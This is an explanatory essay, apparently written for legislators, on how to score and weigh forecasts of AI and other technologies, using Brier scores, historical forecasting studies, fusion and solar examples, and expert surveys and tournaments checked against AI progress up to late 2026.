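The wording of a question can shift the answer much further. In 2016, AI Impacts founder Katja Grace surveyed 352 AI researchers. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes two of her questions. In one, she asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the median answer was 2061. In the other, she asked when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2138.

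The surveyed researchers gave a date for machines doing every occupation that was 77 years later than their date for machines doing every task. It should be no later, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The gap persisted when Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023, with medians of 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations.

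Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, thinks that many respondents had never considered the question and made up an answer on the spot. The occupations question also came after a list of particular jobs, which may have reminded people how hard some jobs are. A senator can correctly quote either 2061 or 2138 from the same survey, depending on whether they want to act or wait.

### Two ways to score a forecast

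To work out a Brier score, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from each stated probability, square the results and average them. Lower is better. Here are three invented forecasts from one person:

| Forecast | Stated probability | Did it happen? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes a national accounting exam by 2027 | 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| AI keeps a company's accounts alone by 2028 | 90% | No | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
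| Half of all companies use AI accountants by 2029 | 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

The average is 1.21 ÷ 3, or about 0.40. This forecaster did worse than someone who answered 50% every time, who would have scored 0.25. Most of the total comes from the miss at 90%, which adds more than twice as much as the miss at 60%.

Unnecessary hedging makes a forecaster's expected score worse. If an event has a 90% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 90% will score 0.09 on average, and one who says 60% will score 0.18.

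A Brier score can be calculated only from a stated probability. If powerful AI has not arrived by the deadline, Anthropic scores 0.25 if "we expect" meant 50%, and about 0.06 if it meant 25%. Redwood's 6% would score 0.004 in that case, and 0.88 if powerful AI does arrive by the deadline. The score is also the same whether the event comes a month late or never.

The "pace of progress" multiplier measures lateness by dividing actual progress by predicted progress, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. Suppose a forecaster predicts that the share of bookkeeping tasks AI can do will rise from 20% to 60% in a year, and it rises to 50%. Actual progress was 30 points and predicted progress was 40, so the multiplier is 0.75. If that pace continues, AI will reach 60% after 16 months instead of 12, but it may not continue, especially if AI is speeding up its own development.

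AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) applied this method to the group's own scenario. The group had predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points against the predicted 13, or about 0.19 of the predicted gain.

The overall result depends on which predictions go into the average and how they are weighted. AI Futures Project reported a pace of about 65%, after first averaging within categories such as computing power and revenue. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Both figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. The group preferred the lower figure because it considers computing power less central than the other categories.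 That choice is reasonable, but a reader who sees only "65%" won't know about it. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues dropped some older predictions from the average and got 70% to 90%.

### Common faults in scorecards

A list of failed predictions, such as Reason's, can't give a failure rate because it leaves out the successes. People who promote short timelines can make the opposite mistake. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit on the *AI 2027* page that an earlier scenario by one of them "got many things wrong", but they name only things it got right. A fair scorer chooses the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, for example by taking every dated prediction a person published in a given year. Alexander graded all the milestones in Grace's survey and counted the experts' errors in both directions.

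When a claim is vague, scorers may grade it by taste. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades a well-known set of AI predictions from 2024. It reasonably marks claims as "open" or "pending" if their dates have not come. But it also marks as wrong a claim that secret algorithms would give American companies a durable lead, because the best Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. Another scorer could call six months a durable lead in such a fast-moving field. If the original claim had no threshold, it should be graded "too vague to score".

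Scorers also sometimes mistake a late arrival for proof that the forecaster was wrong about where the technology was going. Suppose one person predicted in 2020 that a capability would arrive in 2024, another predicted 2060, and it arrived in 2026. The first person missed the date, but a legislature that needed five years to pass a law would have done much better to listen to the first person than to the second. Still, if forecasters could always excuse a miss by saying that the event was merely late, no forecast could ever fail. A forecaster who says this should give a new date and a new probability, and the old forecast should stay on the record as a miss.

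## Setting a base rate from past technology forecasts

Few people who forecast AI have enough resolved forecasts for a Brier score to mean much. A legislator can still use the success rate of other people's past technology forecasts as a base rate. Researchers have graded several large collections of old forecasts and found hit rates from 14% to 76%. Much of that variation comes from differences in how they graded the forecasts.

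### What the studies counted

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel grade the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight experts each rated every forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and a forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% passed, including satellite broadcasts to homes and the widespread use of computers in business, while human hibernation was among those that failed.

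Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates. Muehlhauser thinks they meant that at least 90 of the 100 would come true. If so, they were badly overconfident.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, assessed about 300 forecasts for the US Defense Department. They counted a forecast as successful if its error was within 30% of the forecast's length, so a 1990 forecast for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that 38% to 39% of forecasts of up to ten years succeeded by this rule, but only 14% of longer ones.

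Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army's research laboratory, found much higher accuracy in their sample. They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from works of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior Army scientists to grade them from 0 to 1. A statement scored 1 if anyone in the world had built and tested the system, put it on sale or brought it into use, even as an experiment. The average score was 0.76.

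The two grading rules can give the same forecast opposite grades. Suppose somebody said in 1995 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2010. Kott and Perconti would count a hit, because the weapon existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count a miss, because it came ten years early and their rule allows an error of only seven and a half. Kott and Perconti also dropped vague statements and removed the forecasters' caveats before grading. A larger gap, which they admit, is that they did not count technologies that arrived without a forecast from anyone on their list. Failing to foresee a technology may be the most harmful kind of forecasting error for a legislature.

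*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) is the largest study of long-range forecasts. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned it and chose the documents, which dated from 1964 to 2000 and covered technology, population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources. Mullins found 761 forecasts that were clear enough to grade, but could determine the outcomes of only 435. Under the 30% rule, 152 of those 435 (35%) were hits. Mullins calculated that random guessing would have scored 21%.

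| Study | Forecasts graded | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | An average rating of 2 or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | The event came within 30% of the forecast's length of its date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies expected by 2020 | The system existed in tested form, with partial credit | 76% (average score) |
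| Mullins | 435 forecasts, ten or more years ahead, in six fields | Same rule as Fye and colleagues | 35% |

Open Philanthropy had limited trust in these numbers. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives seven reasons why we can learn so little from old long-range forecasts. Many are too vague to grade. A 1964 forecast, for example, predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but did not specify how accurate they had to be. Others are precise, but nobody kept the statistics needed to check them. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and few expected anyone to check their accuracy. There is usually no simple forecast to compare theirs with, such as a straight line through past data, so it is hard to tell how difficult the prediction was. Studies of past forecasts are not experiments, so they cannot show why one method did better than another.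 Past forecasters may also have worked very differently from present ones.

Muehlhauser was also unconvinced by the 21% figure for a random guess. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* objected that Mullins had read every forecast as a prediction of the approximate year something would first happen, and advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

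### How accuracy changes with horizon, field and method

Fye and colleagues found that long forecasts did much worse than short ones. But in Mullins's sample, where every forecast looked at least ten years ahead, the hit rate hardly changed with range: 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. This is partly because of the 30% rule, under which a ten-year forecast has to come within three years of its date, but a thirty-year forecast can be nine years out and still count. Longer forecasts can therefore have the same hit rate despite larger errors, and nine years is a long time for a legislature deciding when a law has to be ready.

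The difference between fields is more consistent. Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication correct, and 50% or less in every other field. Kott and Perconti's assessors gave forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems an average score of 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles 0.65. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better, though they could not explain why from their data. Albright suggested that forecasters could extend existing trends, because computing power was already rising steadily in 1967 and its cost was falling. That would help with a forecast about the price of computing, but less with one about what a computer will be able to understand.

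Mullins found that forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, and those based on expert opinion 16%. This gap is less reliable than it looks because each figure depends heavily on one report. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a 1964 report by RAND, an American research institute, and some of the things it predicted already existed. It predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. Half of the successful forecasts from numerical trends came from one unusually accurate NASA report. Without that report, the success rate for numerical trends would be about 37%, close to the 38% for computer models.

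Other evidence better supports a preference for numbers. An expanded version of the Defense Department project checked 1,055 forecasts in 2012 and again found numerical trends more accurate than opinion, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. A committee that hears from a distinguished scientist should perhaps give more weight to the scientist's view of what is possible than to the scientist's predicted date.

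More data doesn't always improve forecasts, though. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tests statistical predictions of which technical capabilities would advance in each year from 2005 to 2023. One model used four facts about past advances. Adding twenty indicators about products on the market made it less accurate in most years, and the advances it rated as more likely happened less often than it predicted.

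### Why early dates are common: the case of nuclear fusion

Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that forecast dates were too late as often as too early, contrary to the common claim that forecasts predict technologies too early. But researchers can measure a timing error only for an event that has happened. In Mullins's study, 187 of the 435 forecasts (43%) had not come true, even late. Some of these never can, such as a wrong figure for the economy in 1990. The rest will happen later than forecast, if they happen at all, so leaving them out of the timing comparison makes forecasters look less optimistic than they were.

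The forecasts that reach a legislature are also a biased selection that favors early dates. Government offices, like companies, can gain from early dates, because promising quick results can protect their budgets. People who think a field is about to succeed are more likely to join it and become its experts. Journalists have more reason to repeat a bold claim than a cautious one. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guessed that taking forecasts from optimistic groups could make the median date for AI about two decades too early, and that the preference for publishing early dates added less than a decade.

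Honest forecasters can also expect a technology too soon, because they neglect the steps between the laboratory and the market. A working prototype still needs investors, factories, permits and customers, as the makers of driverless cars discovered. If a product must pass five such steps, and each independently has an 80% chance of going to plan, the chance that all five do is only 33%. Someone who considers the steps one at a time will find each of them likely to go to plan and may not notice that the whole sequence is unlikely to.

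In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, who was presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that within two decades people would learn to release energy in a controlled way from nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun. Seventy years later no fusion plant was selling electricity. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of energy from a fusion reaction started with 2.05 megajoules of laser light. This was a scientific success, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the facility was far from being a power station. ITER, a large experimental reactor in France, missed its original start date of 2016, and in 2024 its managers moved the start of research to 2034.

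People forget that some fusion forecasts depended on funding. In 1976 the US energy research agency published a plan with a different date for each budget. The largest budget would produce a demonstration reactor by about 1990, and the smallest might never produce one. In 1980 Congress passed a law setting a goal of a demonstration plant around the turn of the century, but Congress didn't provide the money. By the late 1980s, spending was below the plan's smallest budget. The plan's early dates may have been too optimistic even with the larger budgets, but they were never tested.

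Sociologists who study expectations argue that a forecast is often an attempt to change the future. In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), Mads Borup, Nik Brown and colleagues describe how promises attract money and allies and give scattered researchers a common goal. Once sponsors accept a promise, researchers come under pressure to meet it. Moore's law, for example, is the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling. Chip companies used it as a schedule for their work, which helped it come true.

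A forecast may help bring in the investment it needs to come true, which is a good reason not to treat an early date as simple dishonesty. This also complicates the base rate, because some past forecasts may have succeeded by attracting that investment. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed a related problem in work on missile guidance. The people who build a technology are often less certain about it than the managers and officials who rely on it, because the builders know what can go wrong. Legislators mostly hear from the managers and officials.

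### When forecasts were too slow: solar power

Official forecasters made the opposite mistake with solar power, underestimating its growth for years. In 2010 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, published a scenario in which the world would have 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. The world had that much by early 2015. The agency says its scenarios show where stated policies would lead and are not forecasts, but many governments and companies used them as forecasts.

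Cost projections were just as far off. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year, and none was as high as 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. At the average projected rate, a $100 system would cost $77 after ten years, compared with about $20 at the actual rate.

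Experts have also underestimated progress in energy technologies other than solar power. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, checked forecasts for several energy technologies against their actual costs in 2019. Forecasts from both experts and statistical models underestimated progress in almost every case, although the models did better overall. The researchers thought this was probably because the whole energy sector was changing, as government policies and market forces pushed new technologies forward together.

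Many forecasters also underrated a feedback loop in solar panel production. Each doubling of total production cut the price by roughly a fifth, and lower prices brought in more buyers, which raised production and cut the price again. German subsidies and Chinese factories sped this up. Official forecasters may also have been more afraid of looking gullible about a fashionable technology than of being too cautious, though that is harder to prove.

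Solar panels are small and identical, so manufacturers had millions of chances to improve them. Fusion researchers have a few enormous machines that take decades to build. A forecaster who knew only this in 1990 could have guessed which technology would arrive early and which late, but many experts who knew much more still got solar power wrong.

### Predictions about AI before 2016

AI researchers have also made confident forecasts with specific dates. Herbert Simon, who helped found the field, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." People often quote this as a forecast of human-level AI, but Muehlhauser, who in 2016 traced many early predictions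 to their sources, points out that Simon expected people to keep an advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation means about 30 years, that forecast was wrong. In a more famous forecast, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the quote may not be accurate, since the article was careless enough to call the computing pioneer Alan Turing "Ronald".

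In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would begin improving themselves explosively in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human mind in about 1994, give or take ten years.

Other researchers were more careful. In 1977 John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", said the field needed conceptual breakthroughs and that these would take "five to 500 years". The first known survey also shows that many in the field did not expect quick success. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported in 1973 on the views of 67 British and American computer scientists. When they gave a date for computers with adult human intelligence, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50 years, which meant after 2022.

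Disappointment with AI's early promises contributed to cuts in public funding. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British government's science funding council and found that no part of the field had yet had the major impact its researchers promised. The government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities, according to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. American military funding fell at about the same time.

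Historians disagree about how deep this first "AI winter" was. Nils Nilsson, who worked in the field, considered 1975 to 1985 a boom, because sponsors were excited about "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. One such program was saving the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

Muehlhauser concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as being a few decades away. The second wave of hype, in the early 1980s, was mostly about products. A legislator who hears that experts have promised human-level AI "every decade since the 1950s" should ask who made those promises and when.

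*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the first large attempt to analyse AI predictions together. Its database held 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range. The experts' dates were often fifty years apart, so most of them must be badly wrong whatever happens.

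Armstrong and Sotala tested the popular joke that AI forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. For 55 predictions, they estimated how long the forecaster would live. If the joke were true, the predicted dates would cluster around the forecasters' expected deaths, but only 12 (22%) fell within five years of them.

A second joke, that AI is always about twenty years away, fit the data better. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 predictions by non-experts. Such a date is close enough to make the work seem important, but far enough away that the forecaster won't soon be proved wrong. Armstrong and Sotala called this weak evidence, and predictions would cluster the same way in a field that really was twenty years from success.

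They also reported that expert predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like 15 earlier predictions that had already failed. AI Impacts later warned that errors in the analysis cast doubt on the comparison with non-experts. The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

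Armstrong and Sotala's explanation for the poor predictions holds up better than their comparison of experts with non-experts. People become good at forecasting when they quickly learn whether they were right, which nobody predicting human-level AI could do. Forecasters are also far better at estimating how long steady work will take than when someone will have a new idea. The paper's example of a problem that needs a new idea was the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had by then been trying to prove for about 150 years.

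### Choosing the comparison class

A base rate depends on which past forecasts count as similar, and this choice of comparison class can decide the answer. Suppose someone says in December 2026 that AI will be able to keep a company's accounts without help by the end of 2031. Each of these classes has something in common with that claim:

| Comparison class | Share that came true |
|---|---|
| Technology forecasts up to ten years ahead (Fye and colleagues) | 38–39% |
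| Computing and communication forecasts for the year 2000 (Albright) | About 80% |
| Long-range forecasts from expert opinion (Mullins) | 16% |
| Predictions of human-level AI that had fallen due by 2012 (Armstrong and Sotala) | 0 of 15 |

A sceptic will take the base rate from the last row and a promoter will take it from the second. The last row is the weakest guide of the four, because every prediction of human-level AI that falls due before it arrives must fail. We would see a long list of failures whether human-level AI was a year away or a century away. The failures do show that people in the field have given confident dates without good grounds. But keeping accounts is a narrower task than matching a human mind, and Simon's chess forecast, which was also about a single task, was wrong about the date but right about what computers would be able to do.

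Some writers use a very large reference class, extending to AI a trend that runs from the beginning of humanity or even from the Big Bang. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) questions whether such a long span is appropriate and notes that the methods used to interpret it fit poorly with those of social scientists who study shorter periods. A forecaster with so much history to choose from can find a trend to support almost any date.

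The first row is the most sensible starting point for the accounting claim because it has the same horizon and doesn't depend on a verdict about AI. If a legislator knows nothing about a technology forecast except that it is dated, a one-third to one-half chance that it comes true roughly on time is consistent with most of these studies. The chance should be higher if the forecast extends a trend that people have measured for years or concerns only what a system can do in a test. It should be lower if the forecast rests on one person's intuition or needs millions of people to change how they work. Forecasts of AI's test scores and costs resemble the solar case because they have plenty of data and fast feedback, but there is no agreed measure of "human-level AI" to extrapolate.

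A legislator should also check what the base rate counts as a correct forecast. In Mullins's sample, 35% of the forecasts came true roughly on time, but another 22% came true too early or too late to count as correct. The margin is strict for near dates. A two-year forecast fails if the event comes eight months late, a delay that would make little difference to most legislatures.

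## Checking expert surveys and forecasting tournaments against outcomes

Since 2016, several organisations have asked large groups of people for forecasts about AI with specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to grade some of the answers. These forecasts are better evidence about AI than a base rate from fusion power or military hardware. They are also better than a collection of famous quotations, because the organisers wrote the questions and chose the participants before anyone knew the outcomes.

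### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has repeated its 2016 survey of AI researchers, which asks separately when machines will outdo people at every task ("high-level machine intelligence") and at every occupation. The table gives the year by which respondents as a group saw an even chance of each:

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
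| 2022 | About 700 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for tasks hardly changed, while the date for occupations moved 26 years later. Fourteen months later, in the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that the date for tasks was now 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, but the 2023 survey also recruited from six publication venues instead of two, so part of the change may come from asking different people. Either way, predictions that can change this much in 14 months are a poor basis for setting dates in law.

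None of these dates has arrived, but the 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing good Python code. Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, checked which of these tasks AI could do by February 2023. The experts had expected about nine, and Levermore judged that AI could do ten, with a range of seven to 15. The count is partly subjective because the survey had asked what a leading lab could achieve within a year if it tried, and labs don't publish everything they could achieve.

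The experts' Brier score was 0.21. It would have been about 0.27 if they had expected every task to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task to take two-thirds as long, so overall they were neither far too optimistic nor far too pessimistic. But someone who gave every task the same 28% chance (nine in 32) would have scored 0.22. The experts were good at guessing how many tasks AI would master but only slightly better than that person at guessing which ones, although Levermore's method of rounding their forecasts made their score slightly worse.

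The experts had given AI at least an even chance of doing eight of the tasks. It could do four of these, including winning at poker, but it still couldn't fold laundry as well as a person or learn Atari games from 20 minutes of play. It could also do six of the 24 tasks they had thought less likely, including writing Python and transcribing speech. AI had progressed faster than they expected with text and code, and more slowly with games and robots.

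A check in 2023 could not detect errors in forecasts for much later dates. The experts gave AI an even chance of winning the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, by 2051, and of devising and proving theorems worthy of the top journals by 2066. Levermore correctly marked both milestones as unmet. Given the mathematical results of 2026, both dates look decades too late.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

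Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade each other, and whether those who made accurate short-run forecasts tended to hold particular views about the long run.

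By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the AI progress that actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
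| Score reached on QuaLITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Giving a low probability to one event that then happens does not by itself show poor forecasting, since unlikely things do happen. But a well-calibrated group should be surprised by slow progress about as often as by fast progress, and fast progress surprised both groups on all four questions. These outcomes are not independent, because one unexpectedly good generation of language models could have produced all of them, so they count as fewer than four separate failures.

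Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

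The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a good reason for a legislature to consult a group instead of a favourite witness. But the median did not beat a simple algorithm that continued the current trend.

Tournament participants also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists, a question that will matter more to legislators when it is resolved. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%.

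### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year, and 421 people took part. They were very different from the superforecasters. According to the research group Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, most had five years' experience in AI or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

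The survey covered five benchmarks related to AI research. The last column below gives the pace-of-progress multiplier, which is above 1 where AI improved faster than the median forecast.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Actual | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; 1 matches a human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
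| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3 model, but some early respondents had seen lower scores. Even so, these are good forecasts for a year in which the best scores on several tests more than doubled.

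The same forecasters did worse on questions about danger and money. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", and it did. Many had argued that a model could not invent a new threat, which Epoch AI thinks was right, but they overlooked that a model could also be rated "high" for giving real help to people with only basic training. They did better on the ratings for cybersecurity and for a model's ability to act on its own, giving 60% and 65% chances to increases that happened.

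The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern about technology. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. That forecast may have been more early than wrong, since many voters told exit pollsters in November 2026 that AI and data centres had influenced their vote.

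### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The AI Impacts surveys came years apart and the tournament ran once, but in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel that answers new questions every month or so. Murphy and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The panel has 339 experts from industry, universities and policy work, and about 60 superforecasters and some 1,000 members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the forecasts extend to 2030 or 2040, but AI has already exceeded several of the near-term ones.

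In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter on the post pointed out that the set then contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and the best earlier models had solved one each. That makes the jump less impressive, but the model still reached 33% about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

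In April 2026 the panel forecast METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best model's time horizon was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

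Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that other panel forecasts were also too low. Most panellists expected AI to help with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

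The panel also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. A benchmark called ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had matched them. Several superforecasters had warned that an early AI win would mean little, because the human score dates from 2024 and AI developers get many attempts. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, adds that on questions taken from prediction markets, no entrant had reliably beaten the market price it received with the question, and neither had the superforecasters.

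The panel's AGI dates are much later than those of AI Digest's respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional who is better than 90% of colleagues. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

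The experts gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2050, but only within the 80% of cases in which the panel agrees at all. On the same condition, they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Counting the other 20% of cases moves the date for an even chance to the late 2050s.

The institute has had to correct its own wording on a similar point. It had presented 23% as the chance of a "rapid progress" scenario by 2030. According to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), it changed this after readers objected that panellists had instead estimated what share of the panel would say this scenario best matched reality.

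The institute repeated a question from its first wave, about how important AI will be by 2040, to see whether opinions were changing. The scale runs to 10, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. In nine months the average expert answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster answer from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters closed about half the gap with the experts, who had been less wrong about AI in the 2022 tournament.

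Forecast dates on Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, have moved much further. In 2020 its users typically put the first general AI about 50 years away, and by 2025 their median was in the early 2030s. The Metaculus question also requires some physical skills, including assembling a model car, so in at least one respect it is no easier than the panel's test.

The panel's two latest waves included questions about major risks from AI, such as catastrophes and cybercrime, and about possible benefits, such as longer lives. Nobody will be able to grade most of the answers for years.

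### Forecasts of a famous proof

The clearest recent failure concerns mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven "Millennium Prize Problems". Mathematicians have solved one without AI. The others included the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed.

Todd describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered an easier question, in which "substantially assisting" a human mathematician would also count. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Forecasts for 2040 varied widely, with a quarter of experts giving 30% or less and another quarter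 giving 81% or more.

A year later, OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier-Stokes problem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), he published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers and confirmed the proof the next day.

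Just before the announcement of a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the Metaculus forecast for one was about 2035, down from the 2040s in July. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks judging the forecasters by these dates is slightly unfair, since many don't keep their predictions up to date. Their real expectation may have been earlier than 2035, but it was still much later than 2026.

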